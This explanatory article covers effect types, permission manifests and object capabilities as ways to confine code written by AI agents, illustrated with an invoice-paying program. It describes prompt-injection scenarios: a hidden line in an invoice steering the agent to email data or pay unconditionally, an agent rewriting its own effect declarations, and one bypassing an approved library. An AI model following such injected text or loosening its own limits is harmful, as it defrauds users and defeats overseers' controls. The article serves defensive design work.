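# Effect types and capabilities for limiting what AI agents' code may do

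## What does it mean for a program to declare what it may do?

Most programs do more than compute a result. A program that adds up a column of figures may also write the total to a file, send it to a server or pay a bill. Anything a program does beyond computing a result is called a *side effect*. Reading a file also counts, because the program then depends on something outside its own calculation. Most programming languages do not require programmers to declare these effects. A function named `format_report` may also delete a folder, and a programmer who calls it can find out only by reading its code or noticing that the folder is gone.

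Programmers and security researchers have found several ways to make the list explicit. A *permission manifest* lists a program's permissions separately from its code, for an installer or a runtime (the software that executes the program) to enforce. An *effect type* is the part of a function's type that lists the kinds of side effect the function may have. An *object capability* is an unforgeable value in a program that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. These ideas are decades old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as "an unforgeable ticket". The ideas have new uses now that AI agents, language models that choose and carry out actions to complete a task, increasingly act by writing programs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these actions often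 run automatically, with little human oversight.

### The rights a program has by default

On an ordinary computer, what a program may do depends on who started it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this *ambient authority*, "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Their example is `open()`, the Unix function for opening a file. The calling program presents no credential with its request. The operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under.

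A program can have far more rights than it needs. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and write one score file. Because it runs with all the player's rights, it could also delete any file the player can delete, or search the player's email for something to sell. A script that an agent runs from its user's account has the same excess of rights, even if its code appears to do little. The risk grows with the credentials available to the script. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes ambient authority in agent systems as the credentials and permissions that an execution environment makes available automatically.

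### Tool calls and whole programs

Agents differ in how much they can do with those rights in one step. In the more common design, every action is a separate *tool call*. The model emits a structured request, usually in JSON format, that names one function and its arguments. Surrounding software runs the function and returns the result to the model before the next step. In the other design, the model writes a whole program that calls the functions itself.

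Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* compares separate tool calls with a program on the task of finding which of 20 team members overspent their travel budget. With separate calls, the model requests each person's expenses, receives more than 2,000 expense lines and adds them up itself. With a program, the model writes a short Python script that fetches the figures, does the sums and prints the names of the two or three people who overspent. The script pauses whenever it needs a tool's result, so the operator's software can still inspect each tool call.

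Models have become good at calling tools from scripts. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from a standard function-calling benchmark, and scripts matched or beat JSON calls for 11 of the models. The other three, all older OpenAI models, did 20 to 27 percentage points worse with scripts, which crashed because the models wrote the escape code for a line break instead of an actual line break. When a task needed 100 independent calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 failed every time with JSON calls and succeeded every time with a script. The benchmark's functions only echo their arguments, so these figures measure whether models write correct calls and are weaker evidence of whether they can finish real jobs.

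An agent that can only make tool calls can do nothing for which no tool exists, so its tool list roughly declares what it may do. A code interpreter weakens that limit. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles bibliographies and must write only entries that come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. With an interpreter, the agent can bypass the approved library and write an invented entry using the ordinary file-writing function. Replacing the interpreter with a single tool that fetches an entry and writes it in one step prevents this, but the agent can then no longer sort or filter entries by program. Anthropic's *code execution with mcp* adds that agent-written code needs a sandbox (an environment walled off from the rest of the machine), resource limits and monitoring, none of which direct tool calls require.

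### One program, three declarations

Suppose a company's agent has to go through the invoices in a folder, pay those that match an open order, and keep a log. The user supplies the open orders as an ordinary list, and the agent writes this:

```python
for invoice in read_folder("/work/invoices"):
    if matches(invoice, orders):
        pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
        append("/work/payments.log", invoice.number)
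```

The function `pay` belongs to a library that connects to the bank, so the program itself needs no network access. But because it is plain Python, it can access everything its user can, including the network. If `matches` comes from a package that someone has tampered with, it can upload every invoice to a stranger's server without any change to the four lines above.

A manifest for this program could read:

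```yaml
read:   /work/invoices
write:  /work/payments.log
pay:    company-account
```

The runtime loads this file before it starts the program, then checks each operation against it as the program runs. When `matches` tries to open a network connection, the runtime blocks it. The program's code does not have to change. Real manifest formats differ in how much of their content is enforced. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a format for web services in which the runtime can contact only the addresses listed in the file. The file may also label an operation "read" or "dangerous", but those labels only inform a separate policy system, and the format does not specify what happens if the file's author picks the wrong label.

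An effect type puts the list into the function's own signature, here in a simplified notation:

```
payInvoices : List Order -> {ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay} Summary
```

The function takes a list of orders, may read files, write files and make payments, and returns a summary. The compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, works out the effects of the body from the effects of its parts and compares them with the declared effects. If `matches` contains a network request, the compiler reports an error and the program never starts. In this plain form, the type gives only the kinds of effect, not the folder or account involved. A library's author can define narrower kinds, as Zhou and colleagues do with `BibIO`, an effect that covers only the three operations of their bibliography library.

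The third version passes the rights in as arguments:

```scala
def payInvoices(orders: List[Order], invoices: ReadFolder^,
                account: Payer^, log: AppendFile^): Summary
```

Here `invoices` is an object that can read one folder, `account` an object that can pay from one account, and `log` an object that can add lines to one file. The caret is Scala 3's mark for a value that may carry capabilities. To see why handing over an object differs from handing over a name, Miller and colleagues compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program receives two names, and to open whatever files a user might name it needs rights over all of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes `cat` the open files, so `cat` needs no other file access for the job. (Unix gives both programs the user's full rights all the same.)

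Parameters like these restrict nothing if the function can also access files in another way. The language has to be *capability-safe*, which means that code can affect the outside world only through capabilities it received from its caller or environment. In Scala's version, the compiler rejects code that tries to bypass these capabilities. The objects themselves check requests while the program runs, such as an attempt to use `invoices` to get a file from the neighboring payroll folder.

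Designers can also combine these styles. *Objects as secure capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes a system in which each program's manifest listed what it needed, and its `main` function, where execution begins, received the matching capabilities as objects.

### Reach, and why a check overestimates it

A program's *reach* is the set of side effects it could have on some input or in some run. Write R for the reach and D for the declared effects. A compiler's effect check is *sound* if it accepts a program only when

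R ⊆ D,

so that every effect the program could have is on the list. The inclusion holds in one direction only, and D may contain effects that never occur.

Suppose the agent adds a line that emails the accountant whenever an invoice's total differs from the sum of its items, but an earlier line has already thrown out every such invoice. No input can trigger the email, but the compiler still requires `Email` in the list because it checks for calls that send email without analyzing the arithmetic. A better compiler would catch this case and miss others. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and the same reasoning applies to whether a program will ever reach a given line. A check that misses no effect must therefore sometimes list one that cannot happen. The *capture set* in a Scala type, which records the capabilities a value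 may hold, likewise over-approximates what the value can reach.

A reviewer therefore learns more from an effect that is missing from the list than from one that is on it. A program that lists `Email` might never send email, but one that omits it cannot send email if the check is sound. A manifest supports the same conclusion, but it relies on the runtime to stop any undeclared operation the code attempts.

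### Before the run, during the run

A *static check* examines a program's text before it runs, and its result holds for every input, including untested ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI calculator on a public website. The developer declares that the agent's program must return a whole number and have no effects. A visitor asks the calculator to delete the server's files and then compute a factorial. The model may write such a program, but the type checker rejects it before it runs, so no files are deleted.

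A *run-time check* examines each operation as the program attempts it, so it can use facts that are unavailable before the program runs, such as the amount on an invoice or the folder a file name actually leads to. However, it may refuse an operation after earlier ones have already taken effect. If the runtime refuses access to the log after the fortieth payment, the money has already gone and the record is incomplete.

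Working systems combine type checking with checks during the run. In a file-access library by Zhou and colleagues, the read function accepts only a special `Path` value, and the type checker rejects a program that supplies a plain string such as `"/etc/passwd"`. But a path inside the permitted folder may contain a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points somewhere else, so the library follows such links during the run and refuses any that lead outside the folder.

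Either kind of check is only as reliable as the software that performs it. The *trusted computing base* consists of the components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold; NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* entry includes hardware and firmware. In their Scala system, Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the capability library, the runtime and an optional local language model that handles confidential text. They treat the agent's main model as untrusted and assume that it may be cooperating fully with an attacker. In the invoice example, the payment library belongs to the trusted base. If `pay` secretly sends a copy of each invoice elsewhere, all three declarations will be wrong and no check on the four-line program will detect it.

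### How little to grant, and to whom

An accurate declaration can still grant far more rights than the task needs. Under the principle of *least privilege*, code should get only the rights its task needs, which for the invoice program means one folder, one log file and one account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that people rarely achieve this in practice because the rights an agent needs change from task to task. A credential that could only read one code repository would have prevented an attack on a coding agent, but the user's next task, repairing a failing build, requires writing to that repository. Agents also lack the person who would normally decide which rights to grant. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent's task comes from a user who types ordinary sentences and may know nothing about security.

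The main reason to make the effort is *prompt injection*, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. Odersky and colleagues distinguish a direct form, where the user's prompt is itself hostile, from an indirect one, where the hostile text arrives in a file, a web page or a tool's output. For example, an agent that processes invoices will probably open a few to learn their layout before it writes its program, and one of them may contain a line addressed to AI systems. *AGENTCAP* (2026) says that ambient authority "turns failures of instruction following into security violations". Filters for such text help, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that they cannot eliminate the problem, and that explicit constraints should determine an agent's authority regardless of whether the model has been misled.

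The invoice declarations would stop the agent from following the hidden line if it were an instruction to email the supplier list to a competitor, since none of them includes email or network access. This protection holds only if the agent did not also write the declarations. A manipulated agent could add `Email` to the list, and the compiler would confirm that the list was accurate. In Zhou and colleagues' system, the developer fixes the type first, and the agent has to produce a program that fits it. The invoice declarations would not stop the agent from following an instruction to pay this invoice whether or not an order exists, because they permit paying invoices.

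### What the reviewer can read off

Without its second line, the one beginning with `if`, the program would pay every invoice in the folder, and all three declarations would still be correct.

| Question about the program | Manifest | Effect type | Capability parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it send email? | No | No | No |
| Which folder can it read? | `/work/invoices` | Not stated | The one its caller passes |
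| Which account can it pay from? | `company-account` | Not stated | The one its caller passes |
| Does it pay only invoices that match an order? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can it pay the same invoice twice? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Does the log record every payment? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A reviewer can answer the first question from any of the declarations, provided the trusted components work. To identify the folder and the account in the capability version, the reviewer also has to read the code that calls the function, usually a line or two. The last three questions are about when the program uses its rights and with what values, so the reviewer has to read the loop, including `matches`, to answer them.

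With more detailed declarations, a reviewer could find some of these answers without reading the code. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which recipient and amount it supplies, how much data comes back, and what it may pass on to another agent. The invoice declarations cover the first level and a little of the third. A payment object that accepted only suppliers and amounts from the order list would cover much more of the third, so the reviewer could worry less about a missing `if`.

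Some consequences of running a program occur outside it. Miller and colleagues distinguish permission, the direct right to use a resource, from authority, which also includes whatever a program can bring about through others. If the company's accounting software imports `payments.log` every night and posts its entries, a false line in the log will change the accounts. The reviewer cannot see this in the invoice program's declarations or its code.

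## How does a type system work out a program's side effects?

To accept the invoice program's declared effects, `{ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay}`, a compiler has to derive them from the program's four lines of code and the signatures of the functions those lines call. David Gifford and John Lucassen developed the method at MIT. *Integrating Functional and Imperative Programming* (Gifford and Lucassen, 1986) used a small, fixed set of effect classes. Lucassen's doctoral thesis, *Types and Effects* (1987), replaced these with an unlimited supply of effect descriptions, and *Polymorphic Effect Systems* (Lucassen and Gifford, 1988) presented the more general approach to a wider audience. Gifford and Lucassen wanted compilers to find parts of a program that could safely run in parallel, rather than to guard against attackers, so they tracked reads, writes and allocations of memory. The same rules work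 for payments and network requests.

Compilers could already estimate side effects in the 1980s, but the standard methods required working out in advance which function calls which. That is impossible in general when programs can store functions in variables and pass them to other functions. Lucassen solved this by having programmers state effects at certain points, so that the compiler could verify them exactly instead of estimating them.

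### The judgement and its rules

Effect systems are built from statements of this form, called *effect judgements*:

Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε

Here e is an expression (any piece of a program that produces a value), τ is the type of that value, and ε is a set of effects. Γ is a list of the names that e may use, with their types. The whole line means that, given Γ, evaluating e produces a value of type τ and has no side effects outside ε.

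A compiler derives such judgements from rules. Wadler and Thiemann (2003), in *The Marriage of Effects and Monads*, give a compact set, and the three below are theirs in slightly simplified notation. In each, the judgement below the line holds if everything above it holds. The first is for defining a function:

```
Γ, x : τ₁ ⊢ e : τ₂ ! ε
──────────────────────────────
Γ ⊢ (λx. e) : τ₁ -> ε τ₂ ! ∅
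```

The notation `λx. e` means a function that takes x and evaluates e. Defining a function doesn't run its body, so the definition's effect is the empty set. The body's effects are recorded in the function's type, after the arrow, and occur only when the function is called. Lucassen calls them the function's *latent effect*. A script that defines a function for deleting files but never calls it does not have the deletion effect.

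Calling a function releases its latent effect:

```
Γ ⊢ f : τ₁ -> ε τ₂ ! ε₁      Γ ⊢ a : τ₁ ! ε₂
──────────────────────────────────────────────
Γ ⊢ f(a) : τ₂ ! ε₁ ∪ ε₂ ∪ ε
```

The effects of calling a function f with an argument a are the union of three sets, because the program first works out which function f is, then evaluates a, and then runs the function's body, and each step can have effects. If a program pays a supplier whose name it reads from a file, `ReadFile` comes from evaluating the argument and `Pay` comes from the function's latent effect, which is the effect of running its body.

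The last rule, *subsumption*, lets the compiler enlarge a set of effects:

```
Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε      ε ⊆ ε′
───────────────────────────
Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε′
```

This is safe because ε is only an upper bound. Lucassen applies the same idea to function types, so a function that only reads files can be used where the program allows reading and paying, but using a function that may also pay where only reading is allowed is an error.

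Lucassen takes the effect of an `if` expression to be the union of the effects of its condition and both branches, as though both branches always ran. He mentions that the effect could depend on the condition's value, but doesn't pursue this because he had decided that effects should never depend on values known only at run time.

### The invoice program, line by line

Suppose the libraries provide these signatures, where `Unit` is the result type of a function that has nothing to return:

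```
read_folder : Path -> {ReadFile} List Invoice
matches     : (Invoice, List Order) -> {} Bool
pay         : (Supplier, Amount) -> {Pay} Unit
append      : (Path, Number) -> {WriteFile} Unit
```

The compiler works from the smallest expressions outward. Reading a variable or a constant adds no effects.

| Expression | Effects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| `read_folder("/work/invoices")` | {ReadFile} | Latent effect of `read_folder` |
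| `matches(invoice, orders)` | ∅ | `matches` has no latent effect |
| `pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)` | {Pay} | Latent effect of `pay` |
| `append("/work/payments.log", invoice.number)` | {WriteFile} | Latent effect of `append` |
| The whole `if` statement | {Pay, WriteFile} | Union of the condition and the two calls |
| The whole loop | {ReadFile, Pay, WriteFile} | Union of the folder read and the loop body |

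Building the summary adds nothing, so the derived set equals the declared one and the compiler accepts the function.

Now suppose that someone tampers with `matches` and adds a call to `upload`, whose latent effect is `{Network}`. If the signature of `matches` still has empty braces, the compiler reports an error inside `matches`, because {Network} is not a subset of ∅. An attacker who controls the package would probably change the signature as well, to `-> {Network} Bool`. Then `matches` passes its own check, but the rule for calls carries `Network` into the `if` statement, the loop and finally the body of `payInvoices`, where the comparison fails:

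{ReadFile, Network, Pay, WriteFile} ⊄ {ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay}

The compiler rejects `payInvoices` although nobody has touched its four lines.

The compiler can reject the extra effects only because someone declared the effects of `payInvoices`. Without that declaration, many compilers would infer the larger set and accept the code. *Koka* (Leijen, 2014) describes a language designed to infer effects this way. In its example, a function that squares a number has the inferred type `int -> total int`, where `total` means no effects. When a print statement is added, the inferred type becomes `int -> io int` without any other change to the code. This is convenient for programmers, but a reviewer should make sure that at least the outermost function has a written limit on its effects.

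### Functions that take other functions

Some functions have no fixed set of effects. The standard function `map` applies a given function to every element of a list, so its effects depend on that function. *Effect polymorphism* expresses this with a variable that stands for any set of effects, here μ:

```
map : (List a, a -> μ b) -> μ List b
```

If the function passed to `map` only formats text, μ is the empty set and the call to `map` is pure. If the function pays an invoice and logs it, μ is {Pay, WriteFile}, and the call has those same effects. Without the variable μ, a library would need a separate `map` for each combination of effects, or a single `map` that declared every effect a caller's function might have.

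A reviewer can also conclude from this type that `map` cannot have any effects of its own, because its code has to satisfy the type for every μ, including the empty set. If someone added an upload to `map`, it would no longer fit its type.

A programmer can also require a function argument to be pure. If `payInvoices` took its matching function as a parameter of type `(Invoice, List Order) -> {} Bool`, the compiler would refuse any matching function that used the network. A matching function that the compiler accepted could still return `True` for a forged invoice.

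These signatures get long, especially for functions that take several other functions as arguments. In *Lightweight Polymorphic Effects*, Rytz, Odersky and Haller consider this verbosity the main obstacle to using effect systems in everyday programming.

### Rows of effects in Koka

Inferring effects gets harder when a function takes two others. Leijen's example calls `f`, then `g`, and then throws an exception:

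```
function foo(f, g) { f(); g(); error("hi") }
```

A type system could represent the combined effect as the union of the effects of `f`, the effects of `g` and `exn`, Koka's label for exceptions. The compiler may then have to solve equations such as μ₁ ∪ μ₂ = μ₃ ∪ μ₄, which have many solutions. If the right side is {Pay, Network}, either variable on the left could hold either effect or both. Tate and Leijen (2010) used inequalities between effects in an earlier version of Koka, but Leijen found that these often became complex in practice.

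Koka now uses *effect rows*. A closed row such as `<exn, div>` lists all the effects allowed (`div` means that the function may run forever). An open row such as `<exn | μ>` lists some effects and leaves the rest to a variable. The type of `foo` becomes

```
foo : (() -> <exn | μ> (), () -> <exn | μ> ()) -> <exn | μ> ()
```

Both arguments must now have the same effect row. If `f` may throw an exception and `g` may run forever, the compiler starts with the open rows `<exn | μ₁>` and `<div | μ₂>` and extends both to `<exn, div | μ₃>`. This shared row overstates each argument's effects but gives the correct combined effect.

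The closed row is the useful one for limiting what code may do. Leijen wrote a function that splits a web application into a part for the server and a part for the browser. The browser part has the closed row `<dom, div>`, where `dom` covers changes to the web page. If browser code directly or indirectly calls a library function that writes to a log file on the server, the compiler rejects it. To forbid one particular effect in Koka, a programmer has to list all the permitted ones, which Leijen concedes is less modular.

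An effect inside a function does not always appear in its type. Koka's `catch` removes `exn` from the row of the code it surrounds, because no exception gets out. Koka also drops memory effects that nobody outside the function can observe. Leijen's Markdown processor changes local variables throughout, yet the compiler inferred that almost all its functions were `total`. Only a handful of functions, such as those that read the input files, had side effects. A reviewer looking for file access could start with that handful. (Koka also has a label named `pure`, which is weaker than `total`. It allows exceptions and endless loops, as Haskell's notion of purity does.)

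### Haskell's monads

Haskell gets the same result with ordinary types. A function of type `Order -> Text` is pure. If it also reads a file, it has type `Order -> IO Text`. It then returns a description of an action, which takes effect only when the main program runs it. `IO` is a *monad*, a type for computations that comes with a standard way of chaining them. `return v` produces the value v and does nothing else. `m >>= f` runs the computation m, passes its result to f, and runs the computation that f returns.

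Wadler and Thiemann prove that monads can carry the same information as effect judgements. They attach a set of effects ε to the monad and write `T^ε τ` for a computation that produces a τ and has effects within ε. A function type `τ₁ -> ε τ₂` then becomes `τ₁ -> T^ε τ₂`. The effect set for `return` is empty, and the set for `>>=` is the union of the sets for its two parts. A function call uses `>>=` twice, so the rule for calls takes the union of three sets.

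Haskell's own `IO` has no such set attached and, as Wadler and Thiemann point out, lumps all input and output together. The invoice program would have the type `[Order] -> IO Summary`, and so would a version that uploaded every invoice. A reviewer can still rely on types that don't contain `IO`. For example, if the function `matches` has the type `Invoice -> [Order] -> Bool`, it cannot upload anything.

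To get a tighter limit, a developer can define a new monad. Leaving out the code for chaining, an invoice library could look like this:

```haskell
module Invoicing (Invoicing, readInvoices, payInvoice, logPayment) where

newtype Invoicing a = MkInvoicing (IO a)

readInvoices :: Invoicing [Invoice]
payInvoice   :: Invoice -> Invoicing ()
logPayment   :: Invoice -> Invoicing ()
```

The first line lists what other code may use. `MkInvoicing`, which turns an `IO` action into an `Invoicing` one, is not on the list. An agent's program that must have the type `[Order] -> Invoicing Summary` can combine the three operations with any pure code. It cannot call Haskell's general function for writing files, because that function produces an `IO ()` and `>>=` only chains computations in the same monad. Zhou and colleagues confine their bibliography agent in this way with their `BibIO` type. Adding `MkInvoicing`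 to the first line would undo the restriction, because the agent could wrap any `IO` action. Haskell also has unsafe operations that bypass the types, so the developer must forbid them separately.

The new type can permit less than its name suggests. For example, `readInvoices` takes no path, so the library's author, not the agent, chooses which folder it reads.

### What the soundness theorem covers

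*Effect soundness* is the theorem that if the rules give an expression the effects ε, then every side effect that occurs when the expression runs is in ε. In the notation used earlier, R ⊆ D for every program that the rules accept. Wadler and Thiemann's version also covers programs that never finish.

The proof follows the program one step at a time. Each step may perform only an effect in the current set, and the rest of the program must have the same set or a smaller one. Lucassen notes that the set shrinks as effects take place and is empty once only a value remains. He also shows that a program behaves the same after the compiler removes all types and effects, so the checks need not slow the program down.

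Leijen proves stronger results for a simplified version of Koka. A program without `exn` in its effect row never ends in an uncaught exception, and one without `div` always finishes. The second result does not require solving the halting problem, because Koka adds `div` to any recursive function that its simple termination checker cannot approve, including many that would finish.

All these theorems assume that the basic operations are labelled correctly. The code inside `pay` contacts the bank, so the rules alone would label it `Network`. Whoever writes `pay` has to relabel it as `Pay`, as the private `MkInvoicing` does in the Haskell library, and no theorem can establish that the new label is accurate.

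Even when the labels are accurate, a set of effects records only the kinds of effect a program may have. `Network` covers both the company's bank and a stranger's server, and `ReadFile` covers any file. The set doesn't record the number of payments, because {Pay} ∪ {Pay} is {Pay}. It doesn't record order either. A program that logs each payment before making it has the same set of effects as one that logs it afterward, but a crash in the first could leave a payment in the log that was never made. Gordon (2017), in *A Generic Approach to Flow-Sensitive Polymorphic Effects (Extended Version)*, observes that most of the theory covers only systems in which order is irrelevant, and develops a general account of those in which it matters. None of these systems can determine whether a payment is wise.

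### The cost of finer labels

More detailed labels could show which server or folder a program uses. Lucassen faced the same choice when tracking which part of memory a program changes. He couldn't use exact memory addresses, because programs allocate memory as they run. He rejected variable names because one name can refer to many locations, and types because programs can convert data from one type to another. He settled on *regions*, groups of memory locations that the programmer defines. An effect such as `(WRITE r)` means that the program may write somewhere in region r.

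The equivalent for files would be a separate label for each folder, such as `Read<invoices>` and `Read<payroll>`. This works if the programmer knows the folders in advance. If the program takes a path from an invoice it has just read, the compiler cannot tell which label applies, so something has to check the path while the program runs.

Finer labels also spread into a program's data types. In Lucassen's system, the type of a list or array had to include its region, so that the region would still be known when the value was passed between functions. He called this the most visible aspect of his system and "probably the most controversial", though he thought it worth the complexity and expected compilers to infer much of the detail. Tate and Leijen instead chose a few broad labels, such as `pure` and `io`, to make signatures easy to read and write.

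An agent changes this trade-off somewhat because the model can write the long signatures, but a person still has to read them. A reviewer given forty folder labels may approve them all without checking them. The invoice program would probably be easier to review if it used a few labels named after business operations, with the folder and account fixed inside the library, instead of a general file label with many variants.

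### Koka, Effekt, Flix and Unison

Four current languages put effects in function types. Each would write the type of the invoice function slightly differently:

```
Koka:    fun pay-invoices(orders : list<order>) : <read-file,write-file,pay> summary
Effekt:  def payInvoices(orders: List[Order]): Summary / { ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay }
Flix:    def payInvoices(orders: List[Order]): Summary \ {ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay}
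Unison:  payInvoices : [Order] ->{ReadFile, WriteFile, Pay} Summary
```

Koka, Flix, Effekt and Unison all let programmers define their own effects and write effect handlers, code that decides what happens when a program requests an effect. They differ more in how they treat functions such as `map` and `foo`. Koka uses rows. Flix, developed mainly at Aarhus University, uses the unions that Leijen avoided and solves the resulting equations with Boolean algebra. It can also exclude an effect by name, so a function can accept any argument except one that, say, blocks. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) cites the Flix research on both features. Effekt, from the University of Tübingen, normally prevents a function argument from outliving the call that receives it. Its version of `map` therefore needs no effect variable, and the argument's effects count where the programmer wrote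 the argument. Unison calls its effects *abilities* and uses variables much like μ. Its built-in `IO` ability is about as broad as Haskell's `IO`, so a useful limit again depends on narrower abilities that a library defines.

Koka, Effekt and Flix are research languages. Microsoft lists Leijen as the researcher behind Koka, which now compiles to C and needs no garbage collector. Koka v3.2.3 came out in March 2026. The company Unison Computing makes Unison, which reached version 1.0 in November 2025.

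## How do object capabilities limit what code can reach?

Object capabilities control which rights code gets, while effect types describe what it may do. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the mechanism in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a design for operating systems that run many programs at once. The system kept a protected list of capabilities for each running program. To use a file, a program gave a position in its list, much as Unix programs refer to open files by number. It could not refer to anything outside the list.

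By 1973 several researchers had noticed that objects in a programming language work in a similar way, because an object's variables hold references to other objects. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) developed this observation into a general model and presented E, a programming language built on it. E grew out of work at Electric Communities, which later released it as open source.

### Four ways to get a reference

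In Miller's model, capabilities are the references objects hold to one another, and objects can affect one another only by sending messages (calling methods) through these references. What an object can do therefore depends on which references it can get, and there are only four ways to get one.

Suppose `account` can pay from the company's bank account, and `matcher`, an object from an outside package, checks whether an invoice has an order. A reviewer wants to know whether `matcher` could ever make a payment.

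| Way | In E | How `matcher` would get `account` |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | (no code) | It held the reference when the program started |
| Parenthood | `def account {...}` | It created the object itself |
| Endowment | `def matcher {... account ...}` | Code that held `account` created `matcher` with the reference built in |
| Introduction | `matcher.check(account)` | Code that held references to both passed it `account` |

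Parenthood gives `matcher` no outside rights, because `matcher` can build a new object only from references it already has. Miller sums up the rules as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of objects, none can ever form.

Here the invoice program links the two, since it holds references to both `account` and `matcher`. Miller distinguishes three sets of rights that matter in such a case. EA is the authority that an object will eventually have, which is generally infeasible to calculate. TA is the bound that follows from the references alone, assuming that every object might pass on everything it holds. BA is a tighter bound that also takes into account how some trusted objects behave. They are related by

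EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA.

TA includes payments by `matcher`, because the invoice program could pass it `account`. A reviewer who reads the program's four lines and sees that they pass `matcher` only invoices and orders can instead use BA, which excludes payments. The reviewer does not have to read the outside package, which may be thousands of lines long.

### What the language must rule out

This reasoning fails if code can get references in any other way. C++ lets a program convert an integer into a pointer, so code could make up a reference that nobody gave it. A capability language needs memory safety to prevent this. It also needs encapsulation, so that `matcher` cannot read `account` out of the invoice program's private variables. Shared global variables are also a problem, because in Java and Smalltalk one object can store a reference in a global variable and an unconnected object can read it.

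Some globals, such as Python's `open`, carry ambient authority. Miller calls these *magic names*, names that the system connects to a source of authority on its own. They matter most when new code enters a running system, as an agent's program does. In the model, a *loader* turns program text into a working object and takes a table that gives a meaning to each name the text uses. If it honors no magic names, its user can run code without understanding it and withhold any right by leaving it out of the table. Java's loader fails this test because it always supplies certain system classes, some of which carry authority. (Joe-E is a restricted version of Java that closes such gaps.)

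*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same rule to programs with missing pieces that a language model fills in. The code that the model writes for a piece can use only the capabilities in scope where that piece belongs.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler recorded usage statistics in a file in the directory SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

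The obvious repairs did not work well. If the compiler refused all file names in SYSX, it would block users who had a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its own rights and its user's, but some programs needed more than two sets of rights. The rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

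Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with rights from two sources and could not specify which rights to use for each file. With capabilities, the compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user who could not write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass to the compiler.

The invoice program is also a deputy. In `pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)`, the company provides the right to pay, but text on the invoice determines who gets the money. Passing `account` as a capability does not change this, because the payee is still only text. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that removing ambient authority makes confusion avoidable but does not prevent it. A program that tries every capability it holds until one works can still be misled.

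### Narrowing and revoking a payment capability

A safer design makes the payee part of the capability. *Attenuation* means wrapping a capability in a new object that allows less. The E function below does this for payments, following a pattern that David Redell described in 1974:

```
def makePayee(account, supplier) {
    var enabled := true
    def payee {
        to pay(amount) {
            if (enabled) { account.pay(supplier, amount)
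            } else { throw("revoked") }
        }
    }
    def gate {
        to revoke() { enabled := false }
    }
    return [payee, gate]
}
```

The user's trusted code calls the function once for each approved supplier:

```
def [payAcme, acmeGate] := makePayee(account, acme)
```

The user's code gives `payAcme` to the agent's program and keeps `acmeGate`. The program can call `payAcme.pay(100)`, but it cannot redirect the money, because the method has no parameter for the payee. A forged invoice in Acme's name could at worst cause a payment to the real Acme. Encapsulation prevents the program from extracting `account` from `payAcme`. When the job is finished, the user's code calls `acmeGate.revoke()`, and every later payment attempt fails.

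`payAcme` still allows payments of any amount, any number of times. The protection it gives also depends on how `account` behaves. If `account` issued receipts containing a reference to itself, and `payAcme` passed one to the program, the program would gain full access to the account. Miller's remedy is a *membrane*, which wraps every capability that crosses the boundary in either direction and can revoke all the wrappers together.

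Attenuation complicates audits. A list of everyone who holds `account` would omit the agent's program, which can still spend the company's money through `payAcme`. Miller points out that a permission list can mislead a security officer in this way even when everyone follows good practice.

### Can capabilities be confined and revoked?

Miller and colleagues argue that it is possible to stop a program from passing on its capabilities and to take them back. They trace critics' claims to the contrary through two decades of research papers.

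Paul Karger wrote in 1988 of capability systems' "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem". W. E. Boebert had made an influential argument for this in 1984. He imagined a program with low security clearance that holds a capability for writing to a low-security area of memory and stores the capability in that area. A program with high clearance, which can read the area, retrieves the capability and uses it to copy secrets there.

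Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Most capability systems, including E, keep the two separate, so a program may be allowed to read data from an area but not capabilities. Under the rule of introduction, a program also needs a reference to the recipient to pass it a capability. A program's creator can therefore confine it by giving it no references that lead outside.

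The claim that capabilities can't be revoked is partly true, since nobody can remove a reference from the object that holds it. After a call to `acmeGate.revoke()`, the agent's program still has the wrapper `payAcme`, but the wrapper no longer does anything. Any copies that the program passed to others stop working too. Karger worried that long chains of wrappers would slow a system down and suggested caching the result, as the operating systems KeyKOS and EROS do.

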